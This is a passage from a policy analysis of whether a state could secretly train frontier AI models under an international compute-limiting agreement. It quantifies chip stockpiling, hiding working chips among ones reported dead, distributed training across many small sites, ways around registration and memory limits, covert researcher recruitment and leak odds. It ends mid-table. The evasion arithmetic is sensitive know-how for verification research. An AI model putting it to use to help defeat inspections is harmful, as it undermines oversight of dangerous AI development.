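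If a chip doesn't respond, however, tracking can show only that it has gone missing, perhaps within days of its diversion, and not where it is. Tracking also can't find older chips that nobody registered. The clause Rehman quotes from the Chip Security Act covers only chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them, so it would leave out chips that stay in the United States, which a treaty would have to include.

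### Setting lawful chips aside in advance

A state can avoid smuggling if it hides chips it already owns before inspectors make their first count. Negotiations would give it plenty of warning. The Institute for Progress reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei stockpiled a year's supply of high-bandwidth memory after American plans to restrict it leaked, nearly six months before the rule took effect in December 2024. This memory feeds data to the processor in an AI chip, and without enough of it the processor is idle much of the time.

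The larger a state's lawful stock, the more easily it could spare 500,000 H100e. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from lawful imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Hiding 500,000 would have taken about 40 percent of that, and the companies that lost the chips would have struggled to explain the drop in their services. But the running case assumes a world with 200 million H100e in 2029, and a state with a tenth of those would have to hide only 2.5 percent of its stock.

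One government decision can also add more chips than years of smuggling. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, its most advanced model approved for China. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have outnumbered the 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling.

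An inventory that starts when an agreement is signed would miss chips that left before then. To find them, inspectors would have to trace chips from old sales records and ask each buyer to produce them or prove what happened to them.

### Making chips at home

China has the strongest reason to build AI chips without American suppliers, and Huawei's Ascend line is the result. The Institute for Progress reported in spring 2025 that the newest model, the Ascend 910C, would have about 60 percent of an H100's speed at inference. But Huawei got some of its parts abroad, using shell companies to buy more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

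Grunewald and Fist estimate that the purchase included 2 to 3 million dies. Each 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of the chips fail during assembly, so the purchase would yield 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips. Each chip has 60 percent of an H100's performance on inference, which makes the total 450,000 to 675,000 H100e, though the figure for training could differ. That is about as many as in the running case and at least three times the largest smuggling case on Epoch AI's list. The purchase was eventually discovered, and a newer American rule requires chip manufacturers to check their customers more carefully.

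Chinese factories could not make such dies or high-bandwidth memory at scale in spring 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. Their output has probably grown since, but demand for American chips has continued. FDD reported in June 2026 that the Chinese military was using more Huawei processors while still buying Nvidia's.

If China cannot make enough advanced chips openly, a hidden factory would do worse. It would need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and etching machines, which carve them out. These machines need regular maintenance, and the leading suppliers are a few foreign companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A hidden factory would have to reveal its location to those companies, learn to do the maintenance itself, or take machines from a known factory, where inspectors could notice they were missing.

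The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress was considering, would tighten controls on whole companies, including SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that supporters hope this would stop firms from buying equipment for older plants and later using it to make advanced chips. The bill would also press allied countries to restrict maintenance, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

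A hidden factory would become more plausible if Chinese companies learned to build and service all these machines themselves. Until then, a state could more plausibly understate the output of a known factory and keep the undeclared chips. To detect this, inspectors would have to count the silicon going in and the working chips coming out.

### Keeping the chips running

The program's stock of chips starts to shrink as soon as it puts them to use, because some fail. The 419 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training run give a rough idea of how fast. If every interruption had destroyed one chip, Meta would have lost about 17 percent of its chips a year. The real rate must have been lower, because software faults and loose cables also stop a run, and technicians can repair some failed parts. If half the interruptions had destroyed a chip, the rate would have been about 9 percent.

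Without replacements, the number of working chips after a given number of years is

500,000 × (1 − yearly loss)^years

| Years without replacements | H100e left at 9% loss a year | H100e left at 17% loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455,000 | 415,000 |
| 2 | 414,000 | 344,000 |
| 3 | 377,000 | 286,000 |
| 4 | 343,000 | 237,000 |
| 5 | 312,000 | 197,000 |

A constant failure rate is a simplification, because electronics often fail most when they are new and when they are old. Data from 54 days of one training run are also weak evidence of how often chips fail in their fifth year. A program could reduce failures by running its chips more gently, but training would be slower.

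Dead chips can also put working ones out of use, because AI servers typically hold eight chips each. At a loss of 9 percent a year, only 47 percent of servers would still have all eight working after one year (0.91^8 = 0.47). Technicians would have to move working chips between servers to keep them in use. At a site with 10,000 H100s, they would handle two to five dead chips every day.

To stay at full strength, the program would need 45,000 to 85,000 H100e of replacements a year. It could set them aside at the start, since chips in storage barely wear. Five years' worth would be 225,000 to 425,000 H100e and would cost $7 billion to $14 billion at lawful 2025 prices. Smugglers could also supply the replacements, which would take only a tenth to a fifth of the flow that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, so an agreement could cut smuggling sharply and still leave enough to maintain an existing stock.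 Replacements from Huawei would take 200,000 to 380,000 dies a year, and researchers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

Ordinary chip failures also give a state a way to hide working chips from inspectors. A state that has 20 million lawful H100e and loses 9 percent a year will report 1.8 million dead chips annually. Unless inspectors collect or destroy the chips reported dead, the state could include working ones and hide 500,000 within months.

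A lawful owner can also return faulty chips under warranty and ask the vendor for help with firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Any such contact risks exposing a covert program. In one smuggling case on Epoch AI's list, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. A covert program could avoid contact with the vendor by freezing its software at a version that works and training its own repair crews, but it would then have to diagnose every new fault alone.

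Switches and optical cables also fail. They should be easier to replace because ordinary data centers use many of the same parts and the tracking proposals focus on chips. The fastest switches and cables are an exception. Most of their buyers build AI clusters, so a large order from an unknown company would attract attention.

Meanwhile, lawful chips improve, and newer ones need only a little over half as much power as H100s for the same work. If the world's lawful stock doubled every year, the hidden program's stock would shrink about fiftyfold relative to it in five years at the lower loss rate. This decline matters a great deal if the open frontier keeps advancing, but much less if an agreement has frozen the permitted frontier, because old chips can still train a forbidden model. After five years without replacements, the surviving chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 94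 days at the lower loss rate and 148 days at the higher one, if they could all work together at one site.

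## What is lost by training across many small sites

Fifty sites of 10,000 H100e can't train a large model as quickly as one site of 500,000. The ceiling of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days assumes that all the chips work as a single machine, and links between buildings are much slower than links inside a data center. The state could lose a tenth of its computing power this way, or more than two thirds, depending on how it trains and which links it can use.

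### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually divide the training text among many groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. In every step, each group processes its share of the text and computes an update, a change to each parameter. The groups then average their updates, apply the result and begin the next step with identical copies. No group can start the next step until the slowest one has finished.

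An update has one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model itself. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 2 bytes per number, it comes to

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB = 1,600 gigabits

A group needs about 27 minutes to send this over a 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) link and 64 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. Real exchanges take longer because the usual way of averaging moves roughly twice that volume over each group's link, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*.

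The chips compute for only seconds between exchanges. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates 0.8 seconds per step for a model with 10 billion parameters and 26 seconds for one with 405 billion. If each step of a 100-billion-parameter model took 10 seconds, the chips would compute for less than 1 percent of the time at 1 Gbit/s and for 14 percent at 25 Gbit/s. The problem is manageable inside a data center because links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second and the cluster sends different parts of the update over many links at once.

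MIRI's draft treaty treats separate machines as one cluster if their links add up to more than 25 Gbit/s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this threshold was chosen because it is below the speed of AI hardware links but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data center. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla calculates that ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years over home connections with a typical upload speed of 0.06 Gbit/s.

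### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training avoids most of the waiting by letting each group train alone for many steps. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every group starts a round with the same parameters and takes H steps on its own text, 500 in the main experiment. The groups then compare where they ended up and make one joint "outer" update:

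Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σ [θ(t−1) − θ_i(t)]

θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t))

θ(t−1) is the shared parameters at the start of round t, θ_i(t) is group i's parameters after its local steps, and k is the number of groups. Δ(t) is the average distance the groups have moved. If the outer update only subtracted Δ(t), the new model would be the average of all the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds.

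Each exchange is as large as before, but it happens only once in 500 steps. With 10-second steps, the 100-billion model would need an exchange about every 83 minutes.

| Link | Time spent computing, exchange at every step | Time spent computing, exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 0.6% | 76% |
| 25 Gbit/s | 14% | 99% |

Later methods cut the waiting further. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues. Others round each number to 4 bits or send only the largest changes. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

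The running case would need those savings because it could train a much larger model. A common rule sets 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, and each token takes about 6 FLOP per parameter. By that rule, a run of 10^27 FLOP would suit a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, each exchange would be 5.8 terabytes and take 31 minutes at 25 Gbit/s. If the program used DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens per step, its 500,000 H100e would take 46 minutes to finish the 500 steps between exchanges. If they stopped for each exchange, they would compute for 60 percent of the time, or 86 percent if the exchange used 4-bit numbers. If the exchange ran in the background, they would compute nearly all the time.

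So each site needs tens of gigabits per second, which a state can get by leasing or laying optical fibre. Simulations by Charles and colleagues give a similar range. To keep chips computing 95 percent of the time on the 405-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needs 324 Gbit/s between groups, while DiLoCo with an exchange every 300 steps needs 13. For DeepSeek-V3 the figures are 687 and 28. That model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so training it requires sending more data for the same amount of calculation. Many recent models share this design, which makes them harder to train across scattered sites.

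### How much less the model learns

In low-communication training, the groups' copies of the model also drift apart between exchanges. Averaging them may produce a worse model than using every group's updates at every step, and the program would then need more FLOP to reach the same ability.

Douillard and colleagues found no such loss in the first experiments, which trained models of 60 to 400 million parameters. Their 150-million-parameter model, trained across eight groups, reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

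But another of their results is less encouraging for a program with fifty sites. When they went from eight groups to 64, each doing as much work as before, total computation rose eightfold but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. A 150-million-parameter model may be too small to benefit from so much parallel work, and ordinary training with very large batches also has diminishing returns.

Charles and colleagues tested the loss more systematically, with an exchange every 30 steps. The table shows the change in prediction error compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text, so a positive number means a larger error.

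| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

These percentages look harmless, but error falls so slowly with computation that 1 percent is expensive. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula for the error with N parameters and M groups:

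error = 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Computation grows with the square of N under the 20-token rule, so a developer has to multiply computation by M^(2 × 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or about M^0.24, to cancel the effect of M groups. That is 1.6 times as much for eight groups, 2.5 times for fifty and 4.3 times for 500. Epoch AI derives a slightly lower figure from the same data, 1.5 times for eight groups, and extends this to 6 times for 10,000, which implies about 2.1 times for fifty.

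The formula may overstate the penalty for large models. It applies the same percentage penalty at every size, but the measured penalty for eight groups shrank from 3.9 to 1.1 percent as models grew. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of groups, and those curves predict that eight groups would match ordinary training at around 10 billion parameters. But they also predict that four groups would do about 0.3 percent better than ordinary training at 10 billion, and in the actual run four groups did 0.3 percent worse.

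More recent tests at Google support the optimistic reading. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters trained with eight groups matched ordinary training on standard tests at each size. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tasks, against 70.1 for the ordinary version. These scores are noisier than prediction error, though, so a loss of 1 percent could go undetected. Neither Google study combines fifty groups with a model of hundreds of billions of parameters, so the penalty for the running case could be anywhere from nothing to a factor of 2.5.

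### What real decentralised runs have achieved

Several companies have trained models over the ordinary internet with chips that belong to many owners. In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described their run as the largest so far. Up to 20 participants at a time contributed to each update, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips. They alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for an average of 70 seconds, over links of 0.5 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.11 Gbit/s for uploads. Compression made each update more than 146 times smaller.

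The table compares this run with three others. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from multiplying parameters by tokens by 6.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | none given |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | computing 94.5% of the time |
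| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 63% of an ordinary cluster's output per unit of computing power |

None of the four runs reached MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 840 times less computation than the largest run known in mid-2025. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the gap between internet runs and the frontier at roughly 1,000 times. Internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020 and frontier runs fivefold, so internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends lasted. But Covenant-72B was less than twice as large as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B, which finished in June 2026, was much smaller than either.

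Most of this thousandfold gap comes from a shortage of chips rather than from dispersal. Covenant-72B ran on the equivalent of about 400 H100s, and each of the fifty hidden sites would have 25 times as many. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible. It mainly doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips this decade, a problem that a state with 500,000 hidden H100e wouldn't have.

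Covenant-72B's results are also weaker evidence of quality than they seem. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and if algorithms had improved threefold a year, an ordinary run in early 2026 could have matched LLaMA-2-70B with about a twentieth of its computation. Covenant-72B used more than half. Part of that shortfall probably comes from the developers' choice of data and methods rather than their network, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. The Consilience checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25.

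Avraham and colleagues deliberately chose harder conditions for Pluralis-8B. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, joined 669 times and left 607 times. The whole network was about as fast as 40 H100s. The 63 percent output figure counts tokens processed, so it leaves out any loss in learning. Training error stayed slightly above that of a reference run in a data center, but the reference used the same compressed model and sparse averaging, so the comparison doesn't measure any loss from those two changes.

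A hidden program would have better hardware than either network. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes volunteers on the internet from large companies that link several of their own clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives an example of the corporate version, a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, or more than 800 MW each. A hidden program's fifty 10 MW sites would each be far smaller, but they would resemble the corporate version in the ways that matter for training: one owner, thousands of similar chips at each site, and links the owner can choose.

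### Failures, mismatched chips and extra staff

In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop the entire run. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo removes this dependence by letting each group of chips train at its own pace while a central computer merges the updates of whichever groups have reported. The paper simulates clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average.

| Simulated chips | Useful time, ordinary training that can drop failed parts | Useful time, 8 groups | Useful time, 16 groups |
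|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 93% |

At about the size of the running case, dividing the chips into groups recovers most of the time that failures would waste. The owner of a single large site could divide its chips in the same way, so this isn't an advantage of hiding. The method does limit the damage if a hidden site loses power or inspectors seize it, since the other sites can continue. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, Avraham and colleagues found that training got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging. If that holds for larger models, seven of the fifty sites could drop out and the program would lose only their computing power.

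The simulation does assume the repair times of a normal data center, and repairs at hidden sites may take longer.

A state that collects chips from several sources will have both fast and slow ones. In the Decoupled DiLoCo test with two generations of Google chips, useful time fell to 84 percent when every group waited for the slowest. It returned to 100 percent when the central computer waited only briefly, with almost no change in test scores. When the central computer didn't wait at all, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A team can therefore solve the problem of mixed hardware, but only if it can tune the method.

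Fifty sites also need fifty sets of transformers, backup power, network equipment and guards. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five employees, so having two technicians on duty at each of the fifty sites takes 500 people, and at 500 sites it takes 5,000. A single large site would have just as many broken chips, but one shared team of technicians could handle them. The extra equipment and staff mainly make the program more expensive and harder to hide, and don't reduce the FLOP the chips deliver.

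### Sites small enough to escape registration

An evader could go further and keep every site below the 16 H100e at which MIRI's draft requires registration. The draft forbids linking such sites for joint work, but an inspector who found one would see a small, apparently lawful collection of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that even groups of 5,000 chips could be combined for a large training run, so inspectors can't safely ignore every site that looks too small for such a run.

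MIRI built a simulator to estimate what this would cost the evader. It extrapolates the losses seen in published experiments to larger networks, including layered ones and ones that split a model between sites. MIRI then added a limit of 1,280 GB of chip memory to the draft, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simulation, the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, and the evader needs five times as many sites.

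Memory matters because each DiLoCo group holds a complete copy of the model. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, since the chips also store updates and running averages. A site with 1,280 GB could therefore train at most 80 billion parameters. Without the memory limit, an evader could choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's older A100, for example, has as much memory as an H100 but about a third of the speed. Fifty A100s would stay within the old limit and have 4,000 GB in total, enough to train 250 billion parameters, whereas the new limit allows only 16 of them.

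There are ways around the memory problem, but they have drawbacks. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a method that lowers the memory each chip needs. The method was used to train a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate chips with 48 GB each, and the result was comparable to centrally trained models. Agora gives each machine only a few of the model's layers, so machines must pass intermediate results along for every batch of text. Even with those results compressed a hundredfold, the outside machines used only about 45 percent of their chips' time.

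MIRI's post summarises a longer study and doesn't give the size of the simulated run or the uncertainty of the results. The direction of the results is still plausible. Splitting the 500,000 H100e into groups of 16 would require 31,250 sites, and the two readings of the Google data imply that training across that many groups takes 7 to 11 times as much computation. MIRI also expects that at least one of the technicians visiting tens of thousands of sites would report the program.

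The memory limit would not affect the fifty larger sites. Each is already more than 600 times the registration threshold, and 10,000 H100s have 800 terabytes of memory, while training the 2.9-trillion-parameter model takes about 46. The rule works against evaders who want each site to look legal, but a state that hides its sites completely does not need them to look legal.

### Why reinforcement learning may lose less

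Developers use reinforcement learning after the main training to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computing power goes into producing the attempts, and separate sites can do that with little communication.

A site that only produces attempts needs a copy of the model but computes no updates, so it sends back only text and scores. Ten thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, come to 400 MB, a five-hundredth of the 200 GB update for a 100-billion-parameter model. Each new version of the model still has to reach every site, but a site can keep using the old version while the new one arrives. According to Epoch AI, developers often use attempts from a version 2 to 5 steps old. These sites also need much less memory than sites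 that compute updates, because they store only the parameters.

INTELLECT-2 did this with a 32-billion-parameter model and more than 800 machines. Producing attempts used four times as much computing power as training on them. At that ratio, forty of the fifty hidden sites could produce attempts while the other ten exchanged updates. Under the two readings of the Google data, training across ten groups takes 1.6 to 1.7 times as much computation, compared with 2.1 to 2.5 times for fifty.

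This would also weaken one proposed safeguard. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but can't exchange updates. Attempts are text, like answers to users, so they would fit within such a limit. A new 200 GB version of the model would take 4.4 hours to arrive at 0.1 Gbit/s, so the limit would slow reinforcement learning but not prevent it.

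The evidence is still limited. INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralised run of this kind at the end of 2025, and the same company trained its larger successor centrally. Reinforcement learning also needs a capable model to start from, which the state must train itself or get elsewhere.

### An efficiency factor for the running case

The dispersal efficiency factor is the fraction of single-site training performance that a program keeps when it spreads its chips across sites. For fifty sites of 10,000 H100e each, it is the product of three terms.

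| Estimate | Learning per FLOP | Time spent computing | Failures and mismatched chips | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Middle | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.3 |

The high estimate assumes that large models lose nothing from training in separate groups, as Google found in tests up to 9 billion parameters, and that exchanges take as little time as in Covenant-72B. In the middle estimate, the state joins its fifty sites into eight regional groups, which Epoch AI calculates would require 1.5 times as much computation. The six or so sites in each region would need dedicated fibre carrying hundreds of gigabits per second to exchange updates at every step. The low estimate treats all fifty sites as separate groups, uses the formula's factor of 2.5 and takes its waiting time from INTELLECT-1. The allowances for failures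 and mismatched chips are judgments, because no public experiment has measured them at hidden sites.

Learning per FLOP is the most uncertain of the three terms and has the largest effect. An experiment with fifty groups and a model of 10 billion parameters or more would narrow the range more than further work on faster links.

| Efficiency factor | Equivalent FLOP in 100 days | Days to the equivalent of 10^27 FLOP |
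|---|---|---|
| 1 (single site) | 1.7 × 10^27 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 65 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 97 |
| 0.3 | 5 × 10^26 | 195 |

With 500 sites of 1 MW, the low estimate would fall to about 0.17, because the formula's factor rises from 2.5 to 4.3.

The factor applies only to runs too large for one site. A single site of 10,000 H100e reaches 10^24 FLOP in three days and 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so the program could break the two lowest proposed bans, or run fifty separate experiments at once, without any loss from slow links. The full factor applies only when the program tries to surpass the largest existing models. Even at the low factor, it would need about 78 days to match a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known in mid-2025.

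## Recruiting and keeping researchers in secret

The efficiency estimates for fifty sites assume a team that can make low-communication training work on mixed and failing chips. Few people have done similar work. A hidden program has to find such people, persuade or order them to drop out of their field, and keep them quiet for years.

### How many people it takes

The leading companies employ far more people than a hidden program would need. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, hiring mostly in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Mint's *AI boom?*. Epoch AI cautions that such totals include many support staff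 and that companies count staff differently.

A program with no customers can do without most of those jobs. Anthropic competed at the frontier in 2024 with fewer than a thousand people in all. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did so with fewer still. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 lists roughly 200 contributors, some of whom labelled data or handled business matters. A reasonable range for the running case is therefore 200 to 1,000 researchers and engineers.

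The sites need more people than the research does, at least at the lower end of the estimate for research staff. The fifty sites need 500 technicians, and keeping two guards on duty at each takes another 500 people. With the researchers, the total is between 1,200 and 2,000, not counting builders, buyers and the officers who vet everyone else.

### Whom a state can recruit

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills that matter for frontier development. The count falls to thousands if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, and rises to tens of millions if it includes every software engineer and AI chip employee.

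Top AI researchers are concentrated in a few countries. The think tank MacroPolo tracked authors at a leading 2022 conference and found that about two fifths of the top researchers worked in the United States and more than a quarter in China. Most other states would have to recruit abroad, where approaching the wrong person could reveal the program before it starts.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the pool shrinks. Suppose the world has 30,000 suitable researchers and a quarter of them work in the state that is hiding the program. If half of those could pass a security check and a fifth of the rest would accept, the state gets

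30,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 750 recruits

Only the first number has a published basis. The resulting number of researchers would be more than enough for a lean program but less than 1,000, and a state with 2 percent of the world's researchers would get 60.

A ban would also deter researchers. Scher expects total effort on frontier research to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level once governments make it a crime, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. The estimate fits private companies and academics better than a state program, which can promise its staff that nobody at home will prosecute them, although they would still risk arrest when they travelled abroad. A state can also reassign people who already work for its own companies, and over a ten-year program it can train students who have never appeared on any foreign list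 of experts.

### What secrecy costs the people inside

Vetting slows hiring and turns away some of the best candidates. A program that needs experienced people wants those with international careers, but these people also have foreign friends, co-authors and former employers. Better screening tools might help, but the usual ones are poor. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require polygraph tests for all their personnel, Scher notes, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

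Recruits also give up publications, a public reputation and the chance to change employers, and a state would have to pay them for that. Outstanding stock options at Anthropic had a paper value of $98 billion at the end of June 2026, IBTimes UK reports, or about $18.5 million for each of its 5,300 employees. This average is crude, because the company hasn't disclosed how the options are distributed and their holders can't turn them all into cash. Matching it for 200 researchers would cost $3.7 billion, less than a quarter of the $16 billion the chips cost, but matching it for 1,000 would cost more than the chips. An agreement that halted frontier work would probably lower the price, since the shares would lose value and many researchers would be looking for work.

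Money does less to make up for isolation. A researcher in an open laboratory can ask a friend elsewhere whether an idea has already failed, or hire someone who has solved the problem before. Practitioners report that many ideas work in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones, so it is valuable to know which ideas to drop. A hidden team has to learn more of this on its own.

Security officers usually make the isolation worse by dividing the work, as they did in the Manhattan Project. A staff of 200 contains 19,900 pairs of people who might help each other, but only 1,900 pairs remain if managers split the staff into ten groups of 20 and forbid talk between groups. This makes failed AI training runs harder to diagnose, because the cause may lie in the data, the code, the network or the chips, and no group sees all four. Managers can relax the rule for a few senior people, but those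 people then become a bottleneck, and each of them knows enough to expose the whole program.

Nobody has measured how much these conditions slow AI research, but even a moderate slowdown would matter. If algorithms improve threefold a year in the open and isolation halves that pace, then after three years the open developers' algorithms will have improved 27-fold and the hidden team's about fivefold. That gap is larger than the entire loss from training across fifty sites in the low estimate. Copying from open work would narrow it.

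The Soviet Union housed nuclear weapons designers in closed towns such as Arzamas-16, which the authorities fenced off and left off public maps. Residents needed permission to come and go. In return, the state gave them better housing, better-stocked shops and higher pay than most citizens had, and living among colleagues made them less isolated. A similar arrangement could work for AI, with the researchers in one town and the chips at fifty sites elsewhere. But Soviet physicists couldn't leave for better-paid jobs abroad. A state whose researchers can leave would first have to take that freedom away, and the researchers would notice the change.

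China has already seen milder restrictions on researchers' travel. In early 2025 the press reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and executives not to travel to the United States, and that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. The reported worry was that staff might give away secrets, which is not evidence of a covert program. Still, travel limits would help such a program by making defection harder and weakening a warning sign. A researcher who stops attending foreign conferences doesn't stand out if most colleagues have stopped too.

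### How staff give a program away

Because so few people can do frontier research, inspectors could try to keep track of nearly all of them. At one interview a day and 200 working days a year, 150 interviewers could see 30,000 researchers annually. In the running case, recruiting for the covert program would leave gaps in the inspectors' list. Of the 7,500 researchers assumed to work in the state, a program of 200 would take about one in 37, and a program of 750 would take one in ten. However, if 5 percent of the 7,500 leave the field each year for ordinary reasons, inspectors would have to tell the recruits apart from 375 people a year who had retired or changed careers.

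The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for interviews by giving inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to protect the researcher from misconduct by inspectors. But a researcher with something to report about a state program would be very unlikely to do so in front of an official from that state.

Rewards and asylum address the same fear more directly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher takes this as a model and adds asylum for the whistleblower's family, because a state could otherwise hold relatives hostage. But a state that hides a program is unlikely to pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the reward. In the running case, 10 percent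 of the chips' value would be $1.6 billion. That is small compared with what those governments would spend on inspections, and probably large enough to tempt a technician to come forward.

Sting operations make it harder for a secret AI project to recruit. If intelligence officers sometimes pose as recruiters for such a project, a researcher who gets a real offer can't tell whether it is genuine, and the safest response is to report it. Stings work best against a program that hires strangers, and do little against a ministry that reassigns its longtime employees.

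Researchers also leave written evidence, since most of them need to record what they have tried. A covert program that restricts notes loses some of its results, but a search could uncover any notes it keeps.

Scher and Thiergart thought whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of both as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The more cautious rating seems right for a state program, because most precedents come from companies and agencies in countries where a whistleblower can hire a lawyer.

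### Estimating the chance of a leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to put numbers on this. He wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago, so he chose assumptions that favour the conspirators. In its simplest form, the chance that someone inside exposes the secret is

P = 1 − exp(−pNt)

where p is the chance that one person exposes it in one year, N is the number of people who know, and t is the time in years. With p at 4 in a million, 10,000 people and ten years, pNt is 0.4 and the chance is 33 percent. Grimes's own formula uses 1 − (1 − p)^N in place of pN, which gives 32 percent.

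The two versions differ more for very large groups, because Grimes's caps expected leaks at one per unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) counted in weeks and found that a secret shared by 887,000 drug company employees would have an even chance of coming out within 11 weeks. With years as the unit, the same formula would give 37 weeks. For a program of a few thousand people, the choice of unit hardly matters.

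A more serious error concerned groups that change in size. The original paper showed the cumulative chance of exposure rising and then falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Critics in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) objected within a week, and one asked whether anything substantial would remain without the faulty part. In March, Grimes replaced the simple product with a running total over time in *Correction* (2016), but the results for groups of constant size still hold.

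Staff turnover increases the number of people who know the secret, because those who leave still know it. If 1,000 of the 10,000 left each year and new people replaced them, 20,000 would know after ten years, with an average of 15,000 over the period. The chance of a leak would rise from 33 to 45 percent.

The result then depends on p, which Grimes estimated from three American secrets that came out. He assumed that by the time each one came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least 50%.

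| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per million people a year |
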